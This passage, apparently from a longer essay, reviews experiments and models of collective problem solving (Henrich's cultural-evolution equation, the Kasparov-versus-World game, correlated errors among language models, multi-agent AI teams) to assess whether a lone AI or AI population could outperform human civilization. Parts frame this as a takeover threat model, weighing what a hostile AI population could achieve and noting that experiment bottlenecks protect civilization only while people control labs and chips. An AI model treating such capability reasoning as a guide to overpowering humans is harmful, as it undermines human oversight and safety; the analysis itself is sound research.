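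In half of the groups, all six players saw one another's results after every attempt. The other groups worked as three separate pairs for the first 36 attempts, and then each player took a turn visiting another pair for three attempts. The fully connected groups were ahead early on, but everybody copied whoever was winning, so the whole group followed one line and had no reason to try the other, where the first steps scored less. On average they reached their best remedy after only 35 attempts. None of these 12 groups found both third ingredients, while seven of the 12 partly connected groups found both and went on to combine them.

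Derex and Boyd designed the task so that the two lines had to be combined, which matters for the result. They note that better-connected groups did better in an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, where players searched a map and could jump to any point on it. Players in the remedy game also could not forget a recipe, while small isolated groups in the real world lose skills. Derex and Boyd therefore expect some intermediate amount of contact to work best.

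This gives some support to premise 3. A single mind resembles the fully connected group, since whatever it learns in one place immediately affects what it tries elsewhere, and it may commit too early to the first promising idea. But the partly connected groups did not have more members than the others, or cleverer ones. They succeeded because of a rule about who could see what, and when. A single AI system could adopt the same rule by making several separate attempts at a problem and comparing them later, although it takes experiments on AI agents to tell whether they benefit from this.

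### One person with a group's working time

Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, found that groups could make more complex virtual artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time. This is one way a group can outperform its best member. However, a group also puts in many more total hours of work, so part of its advantage may come from extra labour.

Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*. They gave 570 people a task in which players made inventions by combining earlier ones. Some worked in chains of four, each person for 25 minutes, and some in groups of two or four. Others worked alone for as long as a whole chain, either in one session or in four sessions on separate days. The people who worked alone on four separate days did better than everyone else, including the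 groups.

The researchers suggest several reasons. People get faster with practice, and a newcomer to a chain has to start from the beginning. Some of what one person has learned never reaches the next. Members of a group may also solve the same problem twice without knowing it. The people who did all their work in one sitting may have become tired or bored.

This is the most awkward laboratory result for premise 3. On this task, giving one person more working time helped more than giving them colleagues, and more working time is much of what a faster machine would gain. The experiment doesn't show that one person could replace a civilization, because four generations of 25 minutes are too short to represent centuries. Derex and colleagues say that no experiment can test whether culture achieves more than one isolated person could in a lifetime. The groups also had no division of labour.

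### The collective intelligence factor

Psychologists have known for a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call what the scores have in common general intelligence, or *g*. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported that groups have something similar, which they called *c*. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025), Woolley's team gave 192 groups of three to five people a series of tasks, and one underlying factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in the scores. A group's score on this factor also predicted how well it would do on a new task, with a correlation of 0.52 for computer checkers and 0.28 for an architectural design, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

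Surprisingly, the members' own intelligence seemed to matter little, as its average had a correlation of only 0.15 with *c*. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading other people's emotions and took turns evenly in conversation. If this is right, how people work together matters more than how clever they are, which is premise 1 on a small scale.

Other researchers have had trouble finding the factor. *g versus c* (2021) reviewed 19 samples covering 1,359 groups. Woolley and her co-authors reproduced *c* in every attempt, while every attempt by independent researchers failed, partly or completely. Most studies also did not report giving the tasks in random order, so tiredness or practice could have linked the scores. Most people score near the top on the test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, which makes it hard to tell them apart. The most direct challenge came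 from Bates and Gupta, who found that members' average IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, according to *High-performing teams*.

Woolley and her colleagues have replied with more data. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (2014) found a first factor that accounted for 49 per cent of the variation among groups that met in person and 41 per cent among groups that communicated only by text. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies, with 1,356 groups, and concluded that the factor is robust and depends more on how a group collaborates than on its members' skill. The pooled analysis is a good answer to the complaint that the early samples were small, but a weaker answer to the complaint about independence, because Woolley co-wrote it and her team had collected much of the data.

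Even if *c* is real, its low correlation with individual intelligence holds only for groups like the ones tested. Among people of fairly similar ability, differences in manners and attention can easily outweigh differences in intelligence. A study of basketball teams whose players were all between 1.95 and 2.05 metres tall would also find that height hardly mattered.

### Unequal members and the game against Kasparov

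None of these laboratory studies tests a group against a mind far more capable than its members, the case premise 3 is about. An experiment on unequal pairs hints at what might happen. In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahrami and colleagues asked two people to spot a faint target in a brief display. Each decided alone, and if they disagreed they talked it over and gave a joint answer. Pairs with similar eyesight did better than their better member did alone, but pairs with very different eyesight did worse.

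The researchers explained both results with one formula. If two people's sensitivities are *a* and *b*, the pair's sensitivity is (*a* + *b*)/√2. Two people with a sensitivity of 1 reach about 1.41 together. A pair with sensitivities of 1 and 0.3 reaches only 0.92, so the better member would have done better alone. The pair beats its better member only if the weaker one has more than about 41 per cent of the other's sensitivity. The weaker partner gets too much influence because people can tell each other how confident they feel but not how far to trust that confidence.

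A group could avoid the loss by always deferring to its best member, but it would then do no better than that member. This applies when everyone is judging the same thing, but not to the copper market, where each firm knows something the others do not, or to work that people can divide.

Kasparov's 1999 chess game against the World team, a group of online voters, is the closest example of a contest between a group and someone better than all its members. Microsoft hosted the game from June to October, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Before each vote, they could read suggestions from four advisers and argue on a bulletin board. Kasparov, then the world champion, won in 62 moves and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

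The World played much better than its typical member could have. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, suggested a new idea on the tenth move, and the outcome stayed in doubt for a long time. But the players could share only a little of their thinking through discussion and voting. A player who saw a good plan could type out a few lines of it, and everyone else had to work out the rest. The next vote might then favour a move that belonged to a different plan. Kasparov avoided these problems because he planned alone. Near the end of the game, a delay kept Krush's advice on one move from reaching the voters in time, and they chose a move that lost quickly.

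The game therefore fits Yudkowsky's claim that slow communication stops many minds from adding up to a better one. It is weak evidence, though, because even perfect communication could not have passed on a plan that none of the players had seen. Kasparov also drew on the knowledge of a society, since he had learned from centuries of recorded chess. He could read the World's bulletin board while its members argued over their next move, but his own notes were private. A lone AI would have the same advantage over any civilization that argues in public.

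## Mathematical models of population size and knowledge

Laboratory groups are small and their generations last minutes, so researchers use mathematical models to work out what would happen to thousands of learners over centuries. The results depend on the assumptions, but anyone can change them and recalculate, so the same models can also suggest what would happen if the learners were machines.

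### How a large population keeps a difficult skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled N people who practise one skill, such as making nets, at different levels. Each learner in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, most commonly by an amount *a*, and the results scatter around that point with a spread *b*. The value of *a* is large when a skill is hard to learn, and *b* is large when learners interpret what they see in very different ways. Henrich assumed that the scatter follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail towards higher skill, so a learner occasionally surpasses the teacher through luck or experiment.

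The best of N people is ahead of the average person by *b* ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and everyone copies the best. The average copy, however, falls short of the teacher by *a* − 0.577*b*. (The 0.577 is Euler's constant, and it appears because the long tail pulls the average above the most common result.) Subtracting this loss from the lead gives

change in average skill per generation = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln N)

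The change is positive only if the population is larger than

N* = exp(*a*/*b* − 0.577)

If *a* is seven times *b*, only about one learner in 1,100 matches or beats the teacher, and N* is about 616. The skill improves by about half of *b* per generation in a population of 1,000 and declines by about 0.7 of *b* in a population of 300. For an easier skill with a ratio of 4, about 31 learners are enough to maintain it. A small society can therefore keep improving its simple tools while its complicated ones deteriorate, which is how Henrich explained the Tasmanian tool kit. A gifted person may reinvent a lost technique, but it disappears again because the next learners copy it badly.

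This supports premise 1, since two populations with identical brains can end up with very different skills. But the effect of population size is only logarithmic. The 800 or so learners whom Henrich assumed for Tasmania could sustain a skill with a ratio *a*/*b* of up to about 7.3, and eight billion could sustain one with a ratio of up to about 23. Ability has a much stronger effect, since Henrich notes that *a* and *b* depend on the learner's mind as well as on the skill. If better learners cut the ratio from 7 to 5, the threshold falls from 616 people to 83. That counts against premise 3, because a modest gain in ability makes up for the loss of most of the population.

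Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, tested how much Henrich's results depend on his assumptions. With a normal distribution in place of the Gumbel, small populations still lost skills, although a population had to shrink somewhat more for the same loss. The assumption that everybody finds and copies the best person matters more. It tends to understate losses, because learners who choose their teachers badly would lose more skill, and to overstate gains. When Vaesen changed a related simulation by Powell and colleagues so that learners chose teachers at random or copied whatever was most common, the benefit of a larger population vanished.

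Two later models change the equation in opposite directions. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* assumes that learning gets harder as knowledge becomes more complex. If *a* grows with the level of skill, progress stops once *a* reaches *b*(0.577 + ln N), so every population has a ceiling. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* gives population size a much larger effect. Each person may invent a tool, so the rate of invention is proportional to N, and each tool's risk of loss is inversely proportional to N. The stock of tools therefore grows with the square of N, and the number of tools that combine earlier inventions grows with its fourth power. Doubling the population would give four times as many tools, or sixteen times as many of these combined tools. That is a much steeper increase than in the Pacific islands, where ten times as many people had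 about twice as many kinds of tool.

### Putting AI copies into Henrich's equation

Henrich wrote the equation for people, and using it for machines is an extrapolation. Copying an AI model's file reproduces the model exactly, which sets both *a* and *b* to zero. Because *b* is zero, any variation has to come from what the copies do next, such as trying different methods or training on different experience. Suppose that in each cycle N copies start from the best version so far, each tries something new, and the best result becomes the next starting point.

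When *a* is zero, the threshold disappears. N* is then 0.56, which is less than one, so a single lineage can accumulate skill without any society. It gains 0.577*b* per cycle. Ten thousand varied copies gain 9.79*b*, about 17 times as much as the single lineage, and a million would gain about 25 times as much as the single lineage. Going from ten thousand copies to a million therefore helps far less than going from one to ten thousand.

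The lone lineage's gain depends on the long tail of the Gumbel distribution. If changes were as likely to harm as to help, a lineage that accepted every change would not improve on average. But a developer can keep the old version whenever the new one is worse, so a lone lineage would still improve.

This weakens premise 3, because the learners in Henrich's model need a large society to make up for what copying loses, and a machine that copies without loss does not. Speed weakens it further. At a ratio of 7, eight billion people would gain about 16.4*b* per generation, which the lone lineage could match in 28 cycles. If a human generation takes 25 years, the lineage would keep pace by completing a cycle about every eleven months.

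That comparison overestimates the machine for two reasons. The equation covers only one skill. A civilization improves many thousands at once because people specialize, whereas a single lineage would have to divide its cycles among them. The calculation also requires a quick and reliable way to identify the best version, which is easier to find in software than in medicine.

The benefit of numbers also depends on how much the copies vary, because *b* multiplies every positive term in the equation. Ten thousand copies with a tenth of the variation gain less per cycle than two copies with all of it. If the copies hardly differ, *b* is near zero and adding more copies brings almost no gain. This illustrates Henrich's worry about populations of near-identical minds, but it gives no reason to think that a lone AI would do better than an AI population.

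### How much ten thousand similar judgments are worth

Similar agents are also bad at correcting one another. Survey statisticians have a formula for a related problem: members of one household tend to answer alike, so interviewing 1,000 people in 250 households yields less information than interviewing 1,000 strangers. Leslie Kish set out the correction in a 1965 textbook. If *n* judgments have errors with an average correlation of *r* between any two, they are worth

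*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judgments. When *r* is 0, the result is *n*, and when *r* is 1, it is one. Ten thousand agents whose errors correlate at 0.1 count as about ten. No number of agents can exceed 1/*r*, and in this example the first hundred already supply 9.2 of the ten.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation among nine language models from seven developers, using 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent votes. A panel of any size with that correlation could not count as more than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas we would expect fewer than one such question if their errors were independent.

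In Kohli's three tests of this kind, panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The comparison favours people, because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so mistakes shared by most people were not counted. Even so, the figures imply that correlated errors would limit any crowd of people, even a whole civilization, to the equivalent of at most about 6 to 12 independent votes on these questions.

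Kohli's models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Communication can also raise the correlation. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found that agreement among copies of a small model on arithmetic problems rose from 0.51 to 0.78 after the copies read one another's answers. Of the remedies tested, only mixing different model families raised the ceiling.

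The strict limit of 1/*r* depends on every pair of agents being equally correlated, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) makes explicit. If the ten thousand agents instead formed a hundred teams of a hundred, with a correlation of 0.1 within each team and none between teams, they would count as about 917 independent judgments rather than ten. Copies of one model are unlikely to divide into such independent teams, but an AI population built from many designs, or one that drew on human advisers, might come closer.

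The formula applies to averaging and voting, but many problems are not solved that way. When one correct answer is enough and somebody can recognize it, a group succeeds if at least one agent finds it. If each agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, a hundred agents have a 63 per cent chance of success and a thousand are almost certain to succeed.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, compared the two situations using thirteen small models. On school mathematics problems, one agent was right 34 per cent of the time, and at least one of 30 copies was right 54 per cent of the time. Voting captured almost none of that gain. Adding copies of one model raises the chance of at least one success only up to the share of problems that the model can ever solve, because every copy has the same limits.

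An AI population is therefore strongest on problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, such as proving a theorem or finding a flaw in a program. It is weaker on questions of judgment, like whether a rival state will retaliate, where nobody can check the answer before acting on it.

### The theorem that diversity can beat ability

Defenders of premise 3 could hope for a stronger result, that groups of varied minds outperform groups of individually better ones. Hong and Page (2004) argued for this with a simulation and a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated a version of the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. The problem in their version is a ring of 2,000 points with random heights from 1 to 100. Each agent has a list of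 three step sizes, such as 4, 12 and 5. It moves forward by one of its steps whenever that leads to a higher point, and stops when none does. In a group, the next agent continues from where the last one stopped, until no agent can reach a higher point.

Nine agents chosen at random reached an average height of 94.82. The nine with the best individual scores reached 92.53 and did worse than the random group on 97.6 per cent of the 1,000 rings. The best agents tended to use the same step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places. On one ring, all nine used both 4 and 12.

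The theorem is much less impressive than the simulation. Thompson, a mathematician, showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem's assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. They imply that every agent sometimes fails alone, that the whole collection always succeeds, and that extra copies of one agent add nothing. Thompson illustrated the proof with six agents. Fifty random draws from the six will almost certainly include all of them, so that group always succeeds. The best fifty out of 10,000 draws will almost certainly be fifty copies of the best agent, so they sometimes fail.

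Thompson objected that the theorem has nothing to do with hiring people, because nobody can clone a job applicant. For AI, this is a reason to take the theorem more seriously, since developers do run thousands of copies of their best model. But the copies in the theorem cannot divide the work. In Thompson's example, ten copies of one algorithm paint the same wall ten times, while agents that can read instructions could each paint a different wall.

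Other critics focus on the simulation and how readers interpreted it. Grim and colleagues think Thompson was mistaken in claiming that the most diverse groups did worse than random ones, and they confirm the original result for random rings. But an agent that does well on one random ring does no better than others on the next, so its success is largely luck. When they made neighbouring points similar in height, so that skill carried over between problems, groups of experts usually won. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) adds that ability can still win in a fairer comparison, even when the able group is quite uniform.

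In practice, a varied team also needs a way to choose among its answers. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) compared AI teams on 42 tasks and found that selecting one member's answer worked far better than merging all the answers. The merged answers lost to a single model more than 80 per cent of the time.

Hong and Page's result gives premise 3 very little support. The theorem assumes that even the best agent sometimes gets stuck. It does not cover the case that premise 3 is about, a mind so much better than the others that it hardly ever gets stuck.

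### Researchers, ideas and scarce experiments

Economists model the growth of knowledge in a whole society. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which the flow of new ideas depends on the number of researchers and on how many ideas people have already found. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses this version:

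growth rate of technology = *k* × S^0.75 / A^2.4

In one model, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate of technology by only about 68 per cent, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Doubling the level of technology cuts the growth rate by about 81 per cent, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Steady progress therefore requires more and more researchers. If their number grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 1.25 per cent a year.

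The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes largely from Bloom and colleagues, who studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that others disagree, arguing that the measurements are flawed or that new technology has become less disruptive while research is as efficient as ever.

The model supports premise 1, since progress depends on the size of the research community. But S measures effective research work, so a system that does the work of a thousand scientists counts as a thousand, whether it is one mind or many copies. The formula has no term for what a thousand different people might contribute that one very capable system would not, so applying it to AI sets premise 3 aside.

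If AI counts as research labour, S can grow much faster than any human population. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a fivefold increase every year for ten years. Technology then reaches about 50 times its starting level, which would otherwise take more than 300 years. The result depends on the form of the equation. The same work also suggests an equation in which growth depends on the logarithm of S, as in Henrich's model, and ideas do not get harder to find. With that equation, the decade would bring only about 70 years of ordinary progress.

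For progress to speed itself up, better technology has to increase research labour. Suppose the number of AI researchers that the same computer chips can run is proportional to the level of technology, A. Growth then varies with A^0.75 / A^2.4, so it slows as technology improves. With these exponents, each 1 per cent gain in technology would have to add more than 3.2 per cent to research labour for growth to accelerate. The exponents describe the whole economy, and research on AI software may be different. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that, with research labour held constant, historical estimates for software also fall short of self-sustaining acceleration. Whether progress speeds itself up therefore depends on how strongly better AI increases the supply of AI research.

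The same kind of model can include Chollet's objection that the slower parts of a system hold back the faster ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) combines thinking with computing power for experiments in a formula economists use for any two inputs. The formula's key number is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input can replace the other. The table shows how research output changes in an invented case where both inputs have equal weight and the supply of experiments stays the same.

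| Elasticity | Output with 10,000 times as many researchers | Output with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 32 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 100 times | no limit |
| 2 | 2,550 times | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experimental resources is 0.5, adding a few researchers achieves nearly as much as adding any number, because the rest lack the resources to test their ideas. If it is 2, extra researchers can largely make up for the shortage, perhaps by designing smaller experiments or reusing old data. The estimated elasticity can therefore determine whether a model predicts an intelligence explosion.

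Economists disagree about how strongly such bottlenecks limit progress. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Jones now emphasizes "weak links", the steps in research that are hard to improve and hold back the rest, while Davidson and colleagues find that runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects that help explain the disagreement. Better AI can do more research with the same chips, and it can take over tasks that only humans could do before. If the set of human-only tasks never shrinks, those tasks soon limit the gains from efficiency, but the bottleneck may disappear before it matters much if the set shrinks quickly. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it may overstate how fast progress could be.

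Limits on how many experiments can be run weaken the case that a lone AI could suddenly leap ahead. But these limits also slow human researchers, so they protect civilization only while people control most of the laboratories and chips.

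## Experiments with groups of AI agents

The equations for populations of learners only suggest how AI copies might gain from one another, but researchers can test this by having real models work together. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. If premise 3 is right, such collectives should do much better than one system working alone, because a society would provide something that one mind cannot get by thinking more.

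### Debate inside a single model

Evans and colleagues based their claim that a reasoning model contains a "society of thought" on a study that two of them had co-written. In that study, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science and logic to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, and to closely related chat models without that training. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four conversational moves in the reasoning: asking a question and answering it, switching viewpoint, contradicting an earlier view, and reconciling two views.

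The researchers found questions with answers about 35 percentage points more often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in its chat counterpart's, after adjusting for length. For QwQ-32B the difference was 46 points. Both models also switched viewpoint much more often than their chat counterparts, and DeepSeek-R1 made more of these moves on harder problems.

To find out whether the pattern helps, the researchers amplified it in a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and chose one that responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They then tested the model on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be solved with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model normally solved 27.1 per cent of them. It solved 54.8 per cent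 when the researchers added the feature to its activity at every step, and 23.8 per cent when they subtracted it. With the feature added, the model also checked its results against the target far more often.

They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same puzzle and rewarded it almost entirely for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and it began to question and contradict itself more, although it was not rewarded for that. Models that had first practised on written dialogues learned faster than models that had practised on solutions in a single voice, scoring 38 per cent against 28 per cent at one early point. A model with no practice of either kind eventually caught up with the models that had practised on dialogues.

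Evans and colleagues say that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy of reasoning models on hard problems, but their causal evidence comes only from small models and mostly from one kind of puzzle. In the large models, they observed only that the conversational moves and accuracy go together. Their rules for counting these moves also assume a good deal, since they treat "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict between perspectives, when a student working alone writes the same thing after noticing a mistake. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes the same model's reasoning without referring to a society of perspectives, as a process in which the model defines the problem, works towards a first answer, reconsiders it several times and then settles on a final answer.

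Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's imitation of a discussion. The answer makes little difference to premise 3. The voices share one set of weights and have access to every word, so none of them can know something the others don't, as the pipe maker did in the copper market. They can still supply doubt and correction. If that is what a society adds to reasoning, a lone AI can provide it for itself, and if the voices are only an imitation, one mind reasons well without a society.

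### Teams against one agent with the same budget

A team of agents often beats one agent because it uses several times as much computing power. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, removed this advantage by giving both the same computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and way of organizing the agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some teams had a lead agent that assigned and checked the work, some debated as equals, and some did both. In others, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers.

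| Task | One agent's success rate | Relative change with a team, from worst design to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

On average, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent. They excelled at financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent read the news about a merger, another read the company's filings, a third assessed its operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, such as looking up a recipe, placing the materials and pressing a button. The teams split these steps into separate jobs anyway and spent their budget on messages. In the Minecraft,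 web and software tasks, the team design that did worst was the one in which agents never checked one another's work.

Using a team instead of a single agent tended to lower performance once the single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The models in the study are now more than a year old, and newer models can do more alone, so teams probably help less on these tasks than they did then. But people will give newer models harder tasks, on which a single agent may again fail often enough for a team to help.

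Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require chaining several facts together. They used four models and gave the single agent and the teams the same amount of reasoning. The single agent was best, or statistically tied with the best, at every reasoning limit except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, the single agent answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly on average, and the best team design, a debate, answered 38 per cent.

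They explain this with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Suppose *Y* is the right answer, *C* is everything that a single agent has in front of it, and *M* is the messages that a team would write on the basis of *C*. The messages cannot contain more information about the answer than their source does:

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. A colleague who reads only your summary of a report can't learn more from it than you could from the report itself. This is a precise version of Yudkowsky's remark about the scientist who has read every paper in the field. It has two limits. A model may use a long and cluttered *C* badly, in which case a team that divides it up can do better. More importantly for the argument about civilization, the theorem assumes that one agent could have all the information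 to begin with. Nobody in the copper market did.

Communication can also waste effort. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared teams of agents that refine one another's work against a simpler method that makes several independent attempts and keeps the best. On one task, finding a short route through 100 cities, the teams' routes were longer than the simpler method's by about 5 per cent with a Gemini model and 7 per cent with GPT-4o. This resembles the virus game of Derex and Boyd, in which people who shared everything all pursued the same approach. Larger teams can also be less efficient. When agents built web applications together in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), the number of tokens each agent used fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose as they grew further.

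With an equal budget, a society of agents beats one agent mainly when the work can be divided and somebody checks it. This counts against premise 3, at least for teams of this size, which had no more than nine members in the scaling study. But the equal-budget comparison is only half of what matters for takeover, because a hostile AI population would not be limited to a single agent's budget. A population that can buy more chips can do more work at once, even if its agents coordinate inefficiently.

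### Conventions and culture among agents

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether AI agents form shared habits that nobody designed, as human societies do. In each trial, 24 copies of one model played a naming game. A program repeatedly paired two of them at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. An agent could recall only its last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention a wider group.

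The researchers used three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model the whole group settled on one letter, within 15 rounds for all but the oldest Llama. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly. Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference on their first move. The bias developed as agents reacted to their early successes and failures.

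Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied the size of the group. They measured how likely each of four models was to choose either of two words after every possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly. Small groups could settle on either word, but above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same one. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. For "her" and "his", two models settled on "her" and two on "his", although single agents of all four models had almost identical preferences.

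If this holds for more important habits, a large population built from one model would develop much the same culture every time. Human groups that start apart develop different customs, so they can learn from one another when they meet. Groups of agents with more limited connections may keep more variety. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), where agents interacted through networks, half of the groups had three or fewer conventions left after about 200 rounds, but only a minority had reached a single one.

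Several experiments have tested whether AI agents accumulate knowledge over generations, usually by letting one set of agents leave advice for the next. *Language and Experience* (2025) did this for ten generations in each of ten games. Performance rose in every game that the players had not already mastered in the first generation. In two games, later players sometimes did worse. In one of these, the reason was that a message could describe only one of several good strategies, which led its readers away from the others.

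Cooperation can also accumulate, depending on the model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game of giving to one another, and the more successful half of each generation survived to advise newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise among copies of Gemini 1.5, and fell among copies of GPT-4o.

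Newer experiments come closer to what people mean by culture. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, had small models (one to four billion parameters) solve mathematics problems, check one another's solutions, store those that passed and train on them. Their scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points on average, and removing parts of the system showed that peer checking contributed most. In *GlossoGen* (2026), strong models invented new languages while working together. Newcomers, including weaker models that could not have built such a language alone, learned some of these languages.

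These results count as cumulative culture under the loose definition that includes homing pigeons. Most don't yet meet the stricter definition, because a capable model could have reached them alone, though the weaker models in *GlossoGen* are a partial exception. Nothing here suggests that machines can't have a culture, but they don't develop one automatically. In the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026), agents built on earlier inventions and formed institutions only when environmental pressure, limited minds and shared artifacts were combined. A larger or cleverer population was not enough on its own. People write things down partly because they forget, so an AI with a vast memory may need culture less than we do.

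### Copies, mixed models and people

Levy hoped that AIs would keep people flourishing because they would need human variety. That hope depends on AIs lacking variety of their own, and there is good evidence that copies of the same AI do. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that two different agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones across seven sets of questions, as one would expect from the formula for the effective number of judgments.

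But those models had seven or eight billion parameters and similar abilities. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams of much stronger models on web research. Mixed teams with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the strong model. Mixed teams that debated gained 2 points, mostly because of their strongest member.

*CuriousTogether* (2026) includes a proof that varied agents outperform any single one, which seems to contradict this. The proof rests on an identity that holds for averages:

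error of the group's average = average error of the members − spread of their answers

Averaging different guesses guarantees a smaller squared error than the members have on average, but the best member may still do better than the group. Suppose the true value is 0 and two agents guess 0 and 10. Their average squared error is 50 and the variance of their guesses is 25, so the group's guess of 5 has a squared error of 50 − 25 = 25, while the agent who guessed 0 has no error. The size of the gain also depends on the question. *CuriousTogether* reports that groups gained 53 to 68 per cent over a single agent on open-ended tasks and 2 to 4 per cent on factual questions, where all the agents gave nearly the same answer.

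Of the remedies Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, only mixing model families helped against shared errors. But this may not be enough, because *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that working together led agents to make the same mistakes even in mixed groups.

Groups of AI agents seem to do better when they include people. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) recruited 503 people for a game in which players guess a hidden word and learn how close in meaning each guess was. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each round began with the best guess from earlier rounds. Groups that mixed people with Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average best score of 87.8. Groups of Gemini alone scored 65.3, groups of GPT-5.1 alone 64.1, and groups that mixed the two models 72.8.

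Gemini-only groups stayed close to the hint in 99 per cent of rounds, even when the hint was poor. When the hidden word was "compass", for example, they kept guessing musical instruments. People with a bad hint tried something unrelated to it, and Gemini's guesses improved when its hints came from people. Human-only groups started more slowly than mixed groups but caught up in the last two rounds.

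This is the best experimental support for Levy, but it is modest. Replacing half of the Gemini players with GPT-5.1 produced about a third of the gain that came from replacing them with people, so another AI model can supply some of the useful variety. The researchers also simply asked the models for a one-word guess, and did not test whether telling them to try unrelated words after a bad hint would have stopped the habit.

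People add much less where AI is already well ahead. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI was 19 percentage points more accurate than people on average over 952 questions, and the best ways of combining the two improved on AI alone by only about 0.3 percentage points. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where the AI was already better, involving people often made the results worse. Combining the two helps when people and AI make different mistakes. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) cites medical diagnosis, where combined judgments beat either alone when their mistakes differed.

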